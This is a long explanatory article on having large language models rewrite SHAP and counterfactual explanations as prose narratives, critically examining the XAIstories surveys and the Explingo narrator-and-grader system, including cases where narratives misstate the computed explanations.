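# Rewriting Explainable-AI Outputs with Large Language Models: Usability Gains and the Risk of Plausible but Inaccurate Explanations

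## What an explanation algorithm produces and what a language model does with it

Explainable AI (XAI) is the branch of machine learning concerned with showing people why a model produced a particular output. Anyone can inspect a short decision tree or a linear formula and see which input moved the result. Deep neural networks and ensembles of several hundred trees often predict better, but nobody can read them that way, so the field calls them black boxes. The usual remedy is post-hoc explanation, in which a second algorithm estimates what mattered to the trained model's output without changing the model. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a survey of such methods, Mumuni and Mumuni (2025) warn that these explanations may not follow the model's true rationale.

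Many of these algorithms return numbers, which people without technical training often find hard to read. Since 2023, researchers have therefore passed these numbers to large language models, programs such as GPT-4 that generate fluent text in reply to a written request (the prompt). The *explained model* makes the prediction, and the language model writes prose, called a *narrative*, from the computed explanation.

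### The numbers

Suppose a lender uses a model to score each loan applicant's chance of repayment from 0 to 1. The model's two inputs, or features, are whether the applicant has a steady job and whether she has savings. One applicant has both and scores 0.80.

A *feature attribution* is a list that gives each feature a number for its share in one prediction. LIME, a common method, gets its list by altering the case slightly many times over, recording the explained model's outputs and fitting a simple linear formula to them. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, went through game theory instead. Their method, SHAP, borrows the Shapley value, a rule for dividing a joint payoff among the players who earned it together. The features are the players and the prediction is the payoff:

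$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here F is the full set of features, S is any group of features that leaves out feature i, and v(S) is the score when only the features in S are known. The bracket holds the change in the score when feature i is added to S. The fraction in front is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i. So a feature's SHAP value is the average change in the score when that feature is added, taken over every order in which the features could be added one at a time.

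Most models cannot run with an input missing, so "known" needs a definition. Lundberg and Lee take v(S) to be the explained model's average output over cases that match the applicant on the features in S. With nothing known, that is the average over everybody, which they call the *base value*. For the lender, let the scores be these:

| What is known about the applicant | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither feature | 0.30 |
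| Steady job only | 0.50 |
| Savings only | 0.40 |
| Steady job and savings | 0.80 |

If the job comes first, it lifts the score from 0.30 to 0.50. If the savings come first, the job lifts it from 0.40 to 0.80. Each order has a weight of one half, and the same goes for the savings:

$$\phi_{\text{job}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.50 - 0.30) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.80 - 0.40) = 0.10 + 0.20 = 0.30$$

$$\phi_{\text{savings}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.40 - 0.30) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.80 - 0.50) = 0.05 + 0.15 = 0.20$$

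The two SHAP values add up to 0.50, the prediction minus the base value (0.80 − 0.30). Exact SHAP values always add up this way, a property Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy. They also require that an absent feature get a value of zero, and that a feature's value not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before, regardless of which other features are present. They show that only Shapley values meet all three conditions among additive attributions.

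The list still doesn't show how much of the rise depends on the two features together. The job alone adds 0.20 and the savings alone add 0.10, but together they add 0.50, so 0.20 of the rise occurs only because the applicant has both. SHAP splits that 0.20 evenly, adding 0.10 to each feature's value.

Exact computation also grows quickly with the number of features. Two features make four groups to score. The loan-default model explained in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (Pratama and Tseng, 2026) has 17 input columns, which make 131,072 groups. SHAP software therefore estimates the values from samples or uses shortcuts for particular kinds of model.

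A *counterfactual explanation* names a small change to the input that would change the model's decision, and it contains no shares. Say the lender approves loans at a score of 0.60 or more. The 0.40 in the table is the average score of applicants with savings. Those who also have a steady job score 0.80, so those without one must score below 0.40, and the lender turns them down. The counterfactual explanation of such a refusal is that the lender would have approved the application if the applicant had a steady job. *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models* (Martens, Hinns and colleagues, 2023) applies the same idea to images, using an algorithm that blurs one part of a photograph at a time and records which blurred part makes an image classifier change its label.

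### The prose

A typical system gets from the prediction to a narrative in four steps.

1. Compute the attribution for the case.
2. Sort the features by the size of their numbers, ignoring the sign, and keep the top few.
3. Put these in a prompt, together with a description of the data and of what the explained model predicts.
4. Have the language model generate the text.

The second step discards evidence by keeping only some of the features. Zytek, Pidò and Veeramachaneni (2024), in *LLMs for XAI*, kept three. Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024), in *How good is my story?*, kept four, for brevity. Pratama and Tseng also kept four and found that, on their loan model, the top four carried on average 72.3% of the total size of a case's attributions, so more than a quarter was lost before the language model received anything.

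Prompts differ mainly in how much they contain besides the numbers. The prompt in *How good is my story?* opens with the purpose of the task, a short account of SHAP and a description of the dataset. Next comes a table that lists each feature's name, SHAP value, value in this case, average value and meaning. The prompt ends with the predicted probability and rules on form and content, including a target of ten sentences. *Explingo* (Zytek, Pido and colleagues, 2024), a system that writes and then grades narratives, uses only one sentence of context ("The ML model predicts house prices") and a list of triples. One example triple contains a feature (the living area of a house), its value (2,090 square feet) and its SHAP value (16,382.07). In the resulting narrative, this becomes a statement that the living space raises the predicted price by about $16,400. SHAP values are in the unit of the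 explained model's output, so without the sentence of context, nothing in the prompt would indicate that 16,382.07 is in dollars.

For the loan applicant, a prompt in this style could run:

> A model predicts whether applicants will repay a loan. This applicant's score is 0.80; the base value is 0.30. Features are in the form (name, value, SHAP value): (steady job, yes, +0.30), (savings, yes, +0.20). Explain the prediction to a loan officer in two or three sentences.

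One narrative that could come back only restates the numbers:

> The applicant's repayment score is 0.80, compared with a base value of 0.30. Her steady job adds 0.30 to the score and her savings add 0.20.

Another adds something:

> The applicant's repayment score is 0.80, well above the base value of 0.30. Her steady job counts most, adding 0.30, because a regular salary makes it easier to meet each monthly instalment. Her savings add a further 0.20.

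The clause about the salary does not come from the prompt. SHAP measures how far the job moved the score but does not give a reason, so the language model has supplied one from its general knowledge. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues call such a reason an *assumption*. Their example is a narrative about a model that predicts football awards, in which many fouls lower a team's chances because people dislike aggressive play. The assumption is that people dislike aggressive play.

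The narratives often include assumptions by design. The content rules in *How good is my story?* include suggesting why each feature might have had its effect. Martens and colleagues asked GPT-4 for a plausible, fluent story about why the explained model could have reached its output. According to Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues, earlier work had trained smaller language models only to summarise the attribution. The added reasons account for much of the newer narratives' appeal, but readers cannot check them against the SHAP table.

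### Explaining unaided, choosing an explanation, rewriting one

Language models have three uses in this field. First, they can explain a prediction *unaided*, with no attribution in the prompt. Second, they can *choose* which explanation to compute. In TalkToModel, a dialogue system from 2023, a user types a question, the language model works out whether the question calls for a feature attribution, a counterfactual explanation or something else, and ordinary software runs the computation. Third, they can *rewrite* an explanation that an algorithm has already computed, which *LLMs for XAI* distinguishes from the other two uses.

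There is some evidence that language models can explain another model's predictions without an explanation algorithm. In *In-Context Explainers*, Kroeger, Ley and colleagues (2023) gave GPT models 16 slightly altered copies of a case, along with the output of the model being explained for each copy, and asked which features mattered most. The features in their sample prompts were named with letters, so the language model could not use what it had read about loans or criminal records. Across eight datasets, they report answers comparable to those of several standard explanation algorithms.

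Results are quite different when the prompt contains a single case. In *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk*, Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a logistic regression (a linear formula) and XGBoost (an ensemble of decision trees) to predict default on loans with 24 features. For each of 500 loans, they gave three language models (GPT-4-turbo, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) the loan's features, its outcome and the predicted probability, and asked for the four most important features. The average overlap with the true top four ranged from 0.06 to 0.23, while picking four features at random gives 0.17 on average. For the logistic regression, Claude and Gemini scored well below the random average.

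Geng and colleagues suspect that the language models relied on general ideas about credit. That is hard to avoid in their set-up, because countless models could have given an applicant the same score and the prompt contains no information to distinguish them. A newer language model would have the same problem. Adding two worked examples to the prompt helped, especially for GPT-4-turbo, which rose to 0.52 on the logistic regression and 0.38 on XGBoost. Kroeger and colleagues supplied far more evidence about how the explained model behaved around the case, which probably accounts for much of the gap between the two studies.

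Researchers expected rewriting to be safer than unaided explanation because the numbers come from an algorithm with a known definition, so the language model does not need to guess them. Readers can also check the prose against those numbers. The designers of Explingo chose rewriting because unaided explanation risks inaccuracy and hallucination, the invention of content with no basis in the input. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) reports the criticism that unaided explanations introduce errors about the explained model that are harder to control. Rewriting is also practical, because checking an unaided explanation requires computing an attribution to compare it with, and that attribution could just as well go in the prompt.

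Geng and colleagues also tested this use. When the prompt included the correct feature ranking, the same three language models reproduced it in 2,999 of 3,000 outputs. The one failure changed a feature's name from delinquencies in the past two years to delinquencies in the past two months. But the models only had to return a ranked list of names, so the test did not cover writing a narrative, which also requires full sentences and the direction of each feature's effect.

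Pratama and Tseng report a case in which the narrative misrepresented the explanation algorithm's output. Following others' recommendations, they gave their loan system's language model only the top four drivers with their signs, instructed it to describe how named features change the risk, and used a setting that makes the output the same on every run. The applicant was 34, earned $92,000 and wanted to borrow $92,000 for a business venture. The model being explained put the probability of default at 0.94, and the size of the loan was by far the largest driver. The narrative omitted the loan size and presented the applicant's age, income and venture purpose as raising the risk, although the algorithm's output showed that all three lowered it.

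This is one case, so it gives no failure rate, as Pratama and Tseng acknowledge. The language model was phi-2, which is very small by current standards, with 2.7 billion parameters. Pratama and Tseng think that what the model had learned about credit in general overrode the numbers. That fits the venture loan error but doesn't fit the income error well, because a high income is generally expected to lower risk, as it did in the table. The prompt also labeled the risk band "high", and a language model that simply listed the applicant's attributes as reasons for that label would have made the same three mistakes. Under either explanation, a correct table in the prompt was not enough to produce a correct narrative.

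### Standards for a narrative

*Faithfulness to the explanation* is agreement between the narrative and the computed explanation. He and Martens illustrate unfaithfulness with a narrative about a school pupil that gives the wrong value for how often the pupil goes out, reverses the direction of weekend drinking's effect, and puts two features in the wrong order of importance. *Completeness* is how much of the computed explanation the narrative reports. *Plausibility* is how convincing the text seems to a reader, whether or not it is true. Four short texts about the loan applicant show how a narrative can have some of these properties and lack others.

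| Text | Agrees with the SHAP values? | Complete? | Plausible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A steady job added 0.30 and savings added 0.20. | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A steady job added 0.30. | Yes | No | Yes |
| Savings added 0.30, because money in hand is the best protection against a missed payment. A steady job added 0.20. | No | Both features, wrong amounts | Yes |
| A steady job added 0.30, because people with jobs get up early. Savings added 0.20. | Yes | Yes | No |

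The text with the swapped numbers is the worrying one because its amounts still add up to 0.50 and its reason is sensible, so a loan officer without the SHAP table cannot tell that anything is wrong. The text about early rising has every number right, and only its assumption is silly. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues count that assumption under plausibility rather than faithfulness because it is not about the table.

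*LLMs for XAI* treats added reasons differently, giving its top mark for context-awareness to narratives that explain what may have caused a feature's contribution. The sentence about salaries and instalments therefore earns a mark on this scale, while another scale doesn't check it. The rubric does not treat more completeness as better. Some readers want every figure and others want none, and the paper tests prompts for both.

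An unfaithful explanation can be more plausible than a faithful one. On German Credit, a public dataset of loan applicants, some SHAP values run against common sense. For example, having no savings, or unknown savings, can count in an applicant's favour, and a narrative that instead calls this a risk sounds more believable than the correct one. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) reports that narratives get the direction of effects wrong more often on this dataset than on the others it tests, mainly because some favourable values sound unfavourable.

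The distinction between faithfulness and plausibility predates these systems. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued that researchers were conflating the two. They gave the example of a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation that does not reflect how the model reached the prediction, and suggested that this may be the worst case. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) goes further and calls the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations an ethical issue. Improving one property also does not ensure the other. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which compares ways of highlighting the words that mattered to a prediction, found a trade-off between one aspect of faithfulness and agreement with the words that people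 had marked.

Jacovi and Goldberg use "faithfulness" to mean *faithfulness to the model*, the agreement between an explanation and how the explained model actually behaves. They argue that human judges cannot assess it, because people who already understood the model would not need the explanation. Their argument does not apply to the kind in the table above, faithfulness to the explanation, which anyone with the SHAP table can check line by line. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes a practical test of faithfulness to the model, which is whether someone who has read the explanation predicts the model's output on similar cases better than someone who has not.

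The first text in the table does poorly on that test. A reader who learns that the steady job added 0.30 will expect the score to drop from 0.80 to 0.50 if the lender loses the information about the job. The score would actually drop to 0.40, because the savings add less to it without the job. Every figure in the text matches the SHAP values, but the reader's prediction is wrong. Conversely, "Without the information about her job, the score would have been 0.40" is true of the explained model, but a checker who subtracted the job's SHAP value from 0.80 would get 0.50 and mark the sentence as an error.

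He and Martens, like Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues, state that they assume the SHAP table is faithful to the explained model and measure only how faithfully the prose reports the table. This assumption keeps the measurement simple, but SHAP values have limits of their own, so a perfect score does not establish that the prose describes the model accurately.

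## XAIstories: four surveys of narratives

Martens and colleagues surveyed readers about such narratives, all written by GPT-4. The first version of their paper, posted in September 2023, reported three surveys. A later version added a fourth, on comprehension, and the journal version appeared in *Decision Support Systems* in 2025. The paper calls a narrative written from a computed explanation an *XAIstory*. A *SHAPstory* is an XAIstory based on SHAP values, and a *CFstory* is one based on a counterfactual explanation. For comparison, Martens and colleagues also had GPT-4 explain some predictions without a computed explanation and called the results *LLMstories*.

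### What GPT-4 received

The SHAPstory prompt opens with the prediction task, the features and the meaning of the label. It gives the predicted probability, the actual outcome and whether the explained model was right, and describes SHAP in a few lines. It then lists the SHAP values for every feature in a table, so GPT-4 has to pick out the important features itself.

GPT-4 is instructed mainly to write a plausible, fluent story. It should base the story on the most influential positive and negative SHAP values, focus on the largest ones, include "potential interactions that fit the story", and end with a short summary, all within eight sentences. The SHAP table doesn't list interactions separately, so any interaction in a SHAPstory is GPT-4's guess.

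GPT-4 also guessed at the reasons for the model's predictions. The model wrongly predicted that one student, who had support from both school and family, would fail mathematics. According to the SHAPstory, the model treated this support as a sign that he needed extra help, but that is GPT-4's assumption.

CFstories cover photographs that an image classifier mislabelled. Martens and colleagues left out correct predictions because the explanation is obvious, as when the classifier recognises a dog from the dog in the picture. After the blurring algorithm finds the regions that change the label, a second vision model names the object in each. The prompt contains the wrong label, the name of the object, the label after blurring and a link to the photograph, which a plugin turns into a written description. GPT-4 then explains in one sentence why that object might have misled the classifier.

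In the running example, the classifier labelled a lighthouse as a missile, and blurring a cloud corrected the label. In its CFstory, GPT-4 suggested that the cloud might resemble the trail of a missile launch. In its LLMstory, written without the counterfactual, it attributed the label to the lighthouse's long, thin shape. That is a sensible guess, but the computed explanation points to the cloud. The two prompts also differed unintentionally, because the plugin described the same photograph once with a clock tower in the background and once with a person flying a kite.

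### Survey 1: the classifier's mistakes

Martens and colleagues sent the first survey to 160 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and kept 82 of them. Most of the others didn't finish or failed an attention check. The remaining 18 had written unusable stories, such as random words or a bare statement that the model was wrong. Excluding them left better human stories to compare with GPT-4's narratives, so it didn't give the narratives an advantage.

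Each respondent saw six photographs with the classifier's wrong labels. In about half the cases, they also saw the counterfactual. They wrote a sentence or two on what might have caused the mistake, then read GPT-4's story and chose whether it or their own was more convincing, or answered that the two were similar.

When both the respondent and the LLM had the counterfactual, 75.4% of 236 answers rated the CFstory at least as convincing as the respondent's own story. Without it, 66.8% of 256 answers rated the LLMstory at least as convincing as the respondent's own. The paper reports that both figures differ significantly from 50% at the 1% level.

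Fifty per cent is too low a threshold because "at least as convincing" covers two of the three answers, so random answers would score 66.7%, almost exactly the score of the LLMstories. For the missile photograph, the answers split into equal thirds, yet the paper still reports a significant majority for the CFstory. Based on the shares for each of the six photographs, respondents preferred the CFstory outright about 39% of the time, called the stories similar 36% of the time and preferred their own 25% of the time. CFstories therefore did beat the respondents' own stories, but by a smaller margin than 75.4% suggests.

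The first version of the paper describes LLMstories as "much worse" than XAIstories in accuracy and convincingness. The gap in convincingness is 8.6 percentage points. Comparing the two rates directly gives a p-value of about 0.035, but this treats all 492 answers as independent, when each person gave six. The two groups also made different comparisons. People who had seen the counterfactual could use it in their own story, which they compared with the CFstory. The others compared an LLMstory with their own story, and both were guesses made without the counterfactual.

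GPT-4 wrote the LLMstories without information about what had caused the mistakes, yet respondents rated them at least as convincing as their own stories in two out of three answers. Respondents had no way of knowing that the story about the lighthouse wrongly blamed its shape. Readers can therefore find a text highly convincing even when it is wrong about the model, if they can't check it.

Martens and colleagues counted a story as accurate if it mentioned the counterfactual. All six CFstories did, compared with 79.7% of the stories by respondents who had seen the counterfactual. But the prompt names the object and asks why it was responsible, so GPT-4 could hardly avoid mentioning it. The measure also doesn't assess the reason a story gives. According to the CFstory about a photograph labelled "rickshaw", the classifier may have linked a person on a wheeled vehicle with the rickshaws that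 people pull by hand in Japan. The story counts as accurate because it contains the word "person". A later version of the paper reports the same figures but no longer calls them accuracy.

Respondents took 68 seconds on average to write a story and 5 seconds to judge GPT-4's, which the paper presents as a tenfold gain in speed. This compares writing with reading, and reading is faster no matter who wrote the text. The difference shows how much work a data scientist might save by not drafting the story, but not whether readers understand a prediction sooner. The six CFstories also run from 25 to 48 words. At an ordinary reading speed of about four words a second, most of them take longer than five seconds to read, and respondents also had to compare them with their own stories.

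### Surveys 2 and 3: lay readers and data scientists

The next two surveys used SHAPstories about two random forests, models that combine the outputs of many decision trees. One predicted whether secondary-school students in Portugal would pass mathematics, and the other predicted whether a team at the 2018 football World Cup would have a player named man of the match. Each respondent judged two narratives.

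Survey 2 had 66 lay readers, again from Mechanical Turk. They saw the case's features, the prediction, whether it was correct, and the narrative, then answered a yes/no question about whether the narrative was a convincing interpretation of the prediction. They said yes in 93.2% of 132 judgements. Those who said no mostly objected that the narrative covered too few features. The journal version adds an experiment on tabular data in which over 78% of participants found CFstories convincing.

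Lay readers did not see any SHAP values, and survey 2 had no rival text to compare with. It is worth checking what one of its narratives did with the numbers. The student in question had, according to the model, a 44% chance of passing, and did fail. These are the largest SHAP values in each direction, where a plus sign means a push towards passing:

| Feature | Value | SHAP value | Treatment in the narrative |
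|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 1 (poor) | +0.0254 | A burden that could affect concentration |
| Mother's education | Higher education | +0.0150 | An advantage |
| Family educational support | No | +0.0125 | A lack |
| Past class failures | 2 | −0.1529 | A mark against the student |
| School absences | 22 | −0.0434 | A mark against the student |
| Going out with friends | Very high | −0.0279 | A mark against the student |
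| Workday alcohol consumption | Low | −0.0199 | "Moderate", and part of an active social life |

The closing summary correctly names past failures, absences and social life, but GPT-4's narrative misrepresents three other factors, and in each case it is more believable than the table. It opens with the student's poor health as a hardship, although this was the strongest push towards passing. It also presents the lack of family support as a drawback, although this too raised the score. Low drinking on workdays oddly counted against the student, but the narrative calls the drinking moderate, which makes the negative effect easier to accept.

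The table lists the features from the most positive SHAP value to the most negative, and GPT-4 also appears to have described the first five rows from the top down and then the last five from the bottom up. As a result, it included the short journey to school (+0.0059) and left out free time after school (−0.0109), although the prompt asked for the largest absolute values. Past failures come sixth in the narrative, even though their absolute SHAP value is more than twice the combined total of the first five rows.

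A lay reader with the feature list could have caught the change from low to moderate, but catching the reversed effect of health required the SHAP values. The 93.2% therefore measures how well the stories read to people who mostly had to trust them.

In survey 3, readers could check each narrative against the SHAP table and a plot of the values, which were shown next to it. Martens and colleagues recruited data scientists from their own network, outside their research group, and 36 of them passed the attention check. These respondents found the narrative convincing in 77.8% of 72 judgements and called it a valuable addition to the plot in 81.4%. The figure for convincingness could be lower than the other group's because the data scientists saw the numbers or because of their training, since the two groups differed in both.

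Both groups also rated four statements about the narratives. The data scientists rated them twice, once for their own use and once with a lay audience in mind. The table gives the share who agreed or strongly agreed.

| Statement | Lay readers | Data scientists, own use | Data scientists, for a lay audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| The narratives are easy to interpret | 92.4% | 61.1% | 91.7% |
| They give more confidence in one's understanding | 79.7% | 38.9% | 91.7% |
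| They lead to an understanding faster | 87.5% | 44.4% | 88.9% |
| They are a valuable addition that one would like to use | 92.2% | 61.1% | 83.3% |

The data scientists split evenly on confidence for their own use, with 38.9% agreeing, 38.9% disagreeing and the rest neutral. The high figures in the last column are experts' expectations about other people. They are good evidence that data scientists would send such texts to clients and colleagues, but weak evidence that the clients would understand more. The lay readers' own answers don't settle whether the texts improve understanding either, because people can feel confident about something they have misunderstood.

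The written comments explain some of the respondents' reservations. Eighteen respondents thought SHAPstories would be useful for explaining single predictions to people outside data science. Six thought the text mostly repeated the plot. Five complained that the stories went beyond the evidence, and one of them described a narrative as "postulating beyond the facts".

Martens and colleagues call this last complaint valid. They reply that narratives inherently involve assumptions, including when a person turns an explanation into a story, and they leave it to future research to spell out and assess those assumptions. The comparison with a human writer is partly fair, because a data scientist who writes up a SHAP table also supplies reasons. But she can be asked where a reason came from and may have looked at the training data, whereas GPT-4 had only its general knowledge and the prompt, which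 included an instruction to be plausible. The complaint was about that instruction as much as about the language model, so a better model given the same prompt would still go beyond the facts.

### Survey 4: understanding a credit decision

Only the fourth survey tested comprehension. It went to 75 people, of whom 68 finished and passed the attention check. They answered questions about a credit-scoring model's decisions, using SHAPstories in one condition and SHAP plots in the other. The first three questions were about how the model had reached its decision, and each had one correct answer. For the fourth, respondents chose the credit decision they would make for a lender that accepts clients of above-average creditworthiness, and an answer counted as correct if it matched the model's decision.

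| Question | SHAPstory | SHAP plot | Difference (points) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: the model's reasoning | 83.8% | 33.8% | 50.0 | below 0.001 |
| 2: the model's reasoning | 64.7% | 48.5% | 16.2 | 0.029 |
| 3: the model's reasoning | 67.6% | 61.7% | 5.9 | 0.237 |
| 4: the respondent's own decision | 44.1% | 44.1% | 0.0 | 0.500 |

This is the best evidence in the paper because the answers are right or wrong regardless of how respondents feel about the text, and the first difference is far too large to be due to chance. Martens and colleagues conclude that the stories help people summarise and understand AI decisions more accurately than SHAP values alone.

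How widely that conclusion applies depends on the questions, since the advantage ranges from 50 points down to 6 across three questions that are all about the model's reasoning. The form of a question can favour prose. When asked to choose the best one-sentence summary of a decision, someone who has read a SHAPstory can compare the options with its sentences. The prompt tells GPT-4 to end with a short summary, so the answer may be in the last lines. Someone with a plot must first work out what the bars mean and then put them into words. Such a question tests a useful skill, because people who receive explanations often need to summarise them, but it doesn't show that the SHAPstory helped them better understand how the model would treat another applicant.

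The comparison also doesn't isolate what the language model contributed. With a fixed template that prints "the three features that most lowered this score were...", readers also wouldn't have to interpret the plot, and the template would never misstate whether a feature raised or lowered the score. If readers did as well with the template, the gain would come from putting the explanation in sentences, not from the reasons the language model added.

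The two formats tied on the fourth question. Martens and colleagues point out that respondents had no prior reason to decide as the model did, and they take the result to mean that people can understand a decision and still disagree with it. That is reasonable, but it also means the question can't measure whether people decide better, since agreeing with the model isn't an improvement when the model is wrong.

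The survey also timed the answers. Respondents preferred SHAPstories to plots for speed (72.1%), as well as for ease, confidence and likelihood of use. But they answered 10.6% more slowly with SHAPstories on average, though the paper finds no significant advantage for either format. The impression of speed that 87.5% of lay readers reported in survey 2 may therefore not reflect a real time saving.

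Martens and colleagues argue that the extra time was worthwhile, because people who took longer over SHAPstories answered more accurately, while extra time on the plots brought no significant gain. Their estimates don't support this contrast. The coefficient per second is 0.00059 for SHAPstories and 0.00061 for plots, or roughly 4% more correct answers per additional minute in both cases, though the estimate for plots is less certain. Careful people may also both take longer and answer better, in which case reading for longer didn't itself improve accuracy.

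*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* cites SHAPstories as substantially improving comprehensibility and preference among lay users and domain experts. The mention of domain experts is a mistake, since Martens and colleagues list as a limitation that they did not specifically target them. For a credit model, domain experts would be people such as loan officers.

### The tenant who became a homeowner

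The later version of the paper also prints a SHAPstory about a loan applicant next to the applicant's features. The model had recommended refusing the loan. In the narrative, the applicant lives in "their own house", but the housing entry in the feature table is "rent".

The table also lists real estate under property, and GPT-4 may have inferred the house from that, although people who own property can rent the home they live in. The narrative has smaller faults too, such as describing savings of less than 100 Deutsche Mark as "significant". It also states that the applicant recently took out a loan of 750 Deutsche Mark for education, but the table appears to give these as the amount and purpose of the loan under consideration.

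Recognizing the housing error requires no view on how SHAP works, because the narrative contradicts a fact in its own input. The applicant would notice the error at once, but a loan officer who had only the narrative would not. The officer could correctly answer a question about the main reasons for the refusal and still believe that the applicant owned a home.

Martens and colleagues used GPT-4's first response each time, so their examples are a fair sample of what the prompt produced in 2023. They expect that repeating the prompt and choosing the best answer would improve the results, but that depends on how one chooses. Choosing the most convincing version would not have removed the house, since nothing about it sounds wrong.

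One of the data scientists in survey 3 remarked that checking a story against the numbers is easier than writing one from scratch. That is probably true, and it makes SHAPstories useful as drafts for someone who has the SHAP table open. Somebody still has to check them, though, and the people who published this error did not catch it. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues later automated part of the check with a second language model, which extracts a narrative's statements for comparison with the table.

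## Explingo: narratives written from examples and graded before display

Checking every narrative against the SHAP table by hand uses up much of the time a language model saves. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) therefore tried to automate the checking. Their system, Explingo, has a language model write a narrative and then grade it, so an application can hide any narrative with a low grade. The grading scales come from a small pilot study.

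### The pilot

Zytek and colleagues published the pilot, *LLMs for XAI*, in May 2024. They used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with two public datasets, one on school results and one on house prices in Ames, Iowa. For three cases from each dataset, the prompt listed the top three features with their SHAP values, their values in that case and their averages. One of the five prompt versions asked only for a short narrative, and each of the other four added a request for a conversational tone, comparisons with the average, no figures, or every figure. With three responses per prompt and case, each model produced 90 narratives.

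The researchers graded these narratives themselves, from 0 to 2. Their soundness scale measures faithfulness to the explanation. A narrative with an objective error gets 0, one with a misleading statement (such as calling a rating of 5 out of 10 "high") gets 1, and one without errors gets 2.

| Average grade (0 to 2) | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Soundness | 1.211 | 1.789 |
| Completeness | 1.422 | 1.700 |
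| Fluency | 0.811 | 0.778 |
| Context-awareness | 0.522 | 0.889 |

GPT-4 lost 19 of the 180 available points for soundness, so between 10 and 19 of its 90 narratives contained something wrong or misleading. For GPT-3.5, the range is 36 to 71. Zytek and colleagues thought that high-stakes decisions would require every narrative to score 2, the maximum. They also call GPT-3.5 the more fluent model, but it led by only three points over 90 narratives.

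Twenty people from Prolific, an online recruitment service, saw six of the best-rated narratives and six bar charts of the same cases. They rated the narratives 4.55 out of 5 for being clear and understandable, against 3.57 for the charts. Twelve preferred narratives overall, four preferred charts and the rest had no preference.

Every question was subjective. Participants gave the narratives 4.44 for "I understand how the algorithm works", although nobody can learn how the algorithm works from three SHAP values for one house. They also rated narratives higher for knowing when to trust the algorithm (3.86 against 3.09), but the researchers didn't check whether participants trusted it at the right times. And because the researchers had picked their best narratives, the ratings don't measure how people react to a faulty one.

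The lead researcher later became wary of this kind of evidence. Her doctoral thesis, *Systems for Usable Machine Learning* (Zytek, 2025), describes years of work with child welfare screeners and wind turbine analysts. When developers showed these users a proposed tool and asked for open-ended feedback, the users tended to give generic approval. Zytek explains that people have little reason to turn down extra information because they can always ignore it, and that they find it hard to imagine using something they have never had. She recommends watching users complete real tasks with the tool.

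### The Narrator

Explingo followed in December 2024. Its two parts, the Narrator and the Grader, both run on GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in May 2024 that is now several generations old. The Narrator's prompt contains the sentence of context, the list of features with their SHAP values, a short instruction to turn the explanation into a readable narrative, and examples that set the style.

For a new application, the user computes SHAP values for about five varied cases and writes a short narrative for each. The prompt includes some of these pairs of SHAP values and narratives. In MIT News' *Enabling AI to explain its predictions in plain language*, Zytek explains that users find it easier to write what they want to see than to define it. The same article reports that adding more style guidelines to the prompt made errors more likely.

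The examples change the text greatly. Without them, GPT-4o wrote that the living area raised a house's price "by 16382.07 units". A sentence in the style of that dataset's examples would state roughly that the house's relatively large living space raised its predicted price by about $16,000.

The phrase "relatively large" is a problem because Zytek and colleagues left each feature's average out of the Explingo prompt, although the pilot's prompt had listed it. If the examples contain comparisons, the Narrator will imitate them without information about what is large for a house in Ames.

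Hand-written examples are also scarce and, as Zytek and colleagues note, may be incomplete or inaccurate, so the team added *bootstrapped* examples written by GPT-4o. A program generates more narratives from the hand-written examples and keeps those that the Grader scores at full marks for accuracy, completeness and fluency, and at least 3.5 out of 4 for conciseness.

### The Grader

The Grader scores four properties, three of them by prompting GPT-4o and one by counting words.

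| Property | Basis for the grade | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The SHAP values and the narrative | 1 if every value and direction in the text is right, even if features are missing; otherwise 0 |
| Completeness | The SHAP values and the narrative | 0 if a feature is missing; 1 if a value or direction is missing; 2 if everything is there |
| Fluency | The narrative and up to five hand-written examples | 0 (very dissimilar in style) to 4 (very similar) |
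| Conciseness | Word count | 0 to 4 |

Explingo grades fluency by how closely a narrative resembles the examples, so one that perfectly copies a stilted example gets full marks for fluency. Zytek and colleagues first planned to grade how natural a text sounds in general, but the users they spoke to wanted different styles.

Conciseness depends on the number of words L, the number of features n and a limit m on the words per feature:

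$$S = \begin{cases} 4 & \text{if } L \le nm \\ 4\left(2 - \dfrac{L}{nm}\right) & \text{if } nm < L < 2nm \\ 0 & \text{if } L \ge 2nm \end{cases}$$

If a narrative covers two features and the limit is 15 words per feature, it scores 4 at up to 30 words, 2 at 45 words and 0 at 60 words. In the experiments, the limit was 90% of the length of the longest feature description in the examples.

GPT-4o grades each narrative five times on each of the other three properties, and the Grader averages the grades. The Grader raises an alert if fewer than four of the five grades agree, which never happened. This shows the grades are stable, but GPT-4o could misread a narrative the same way all five times.

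The total is a weighted sum of accuracy A, completeness C, fluency F and conciseness S:

$$G = 4A + 2C + F + S$$

These weights put all four properties on a scale of 0 to 4, for a maximum total of 16. Users can change the weights, for instance to make accuracy count for more.

### Correcting the Grader's mistakes

The first accuracy prompt only asked GPT-4o how accurate the narrative was, and it marked accurate narratives as inaccurate because they left out some values. It also regularly missed errors in the direction of a feature's effect when the values were right, so a narrative with the correct living area could pass even if it wrongly described the area as lowering the price.

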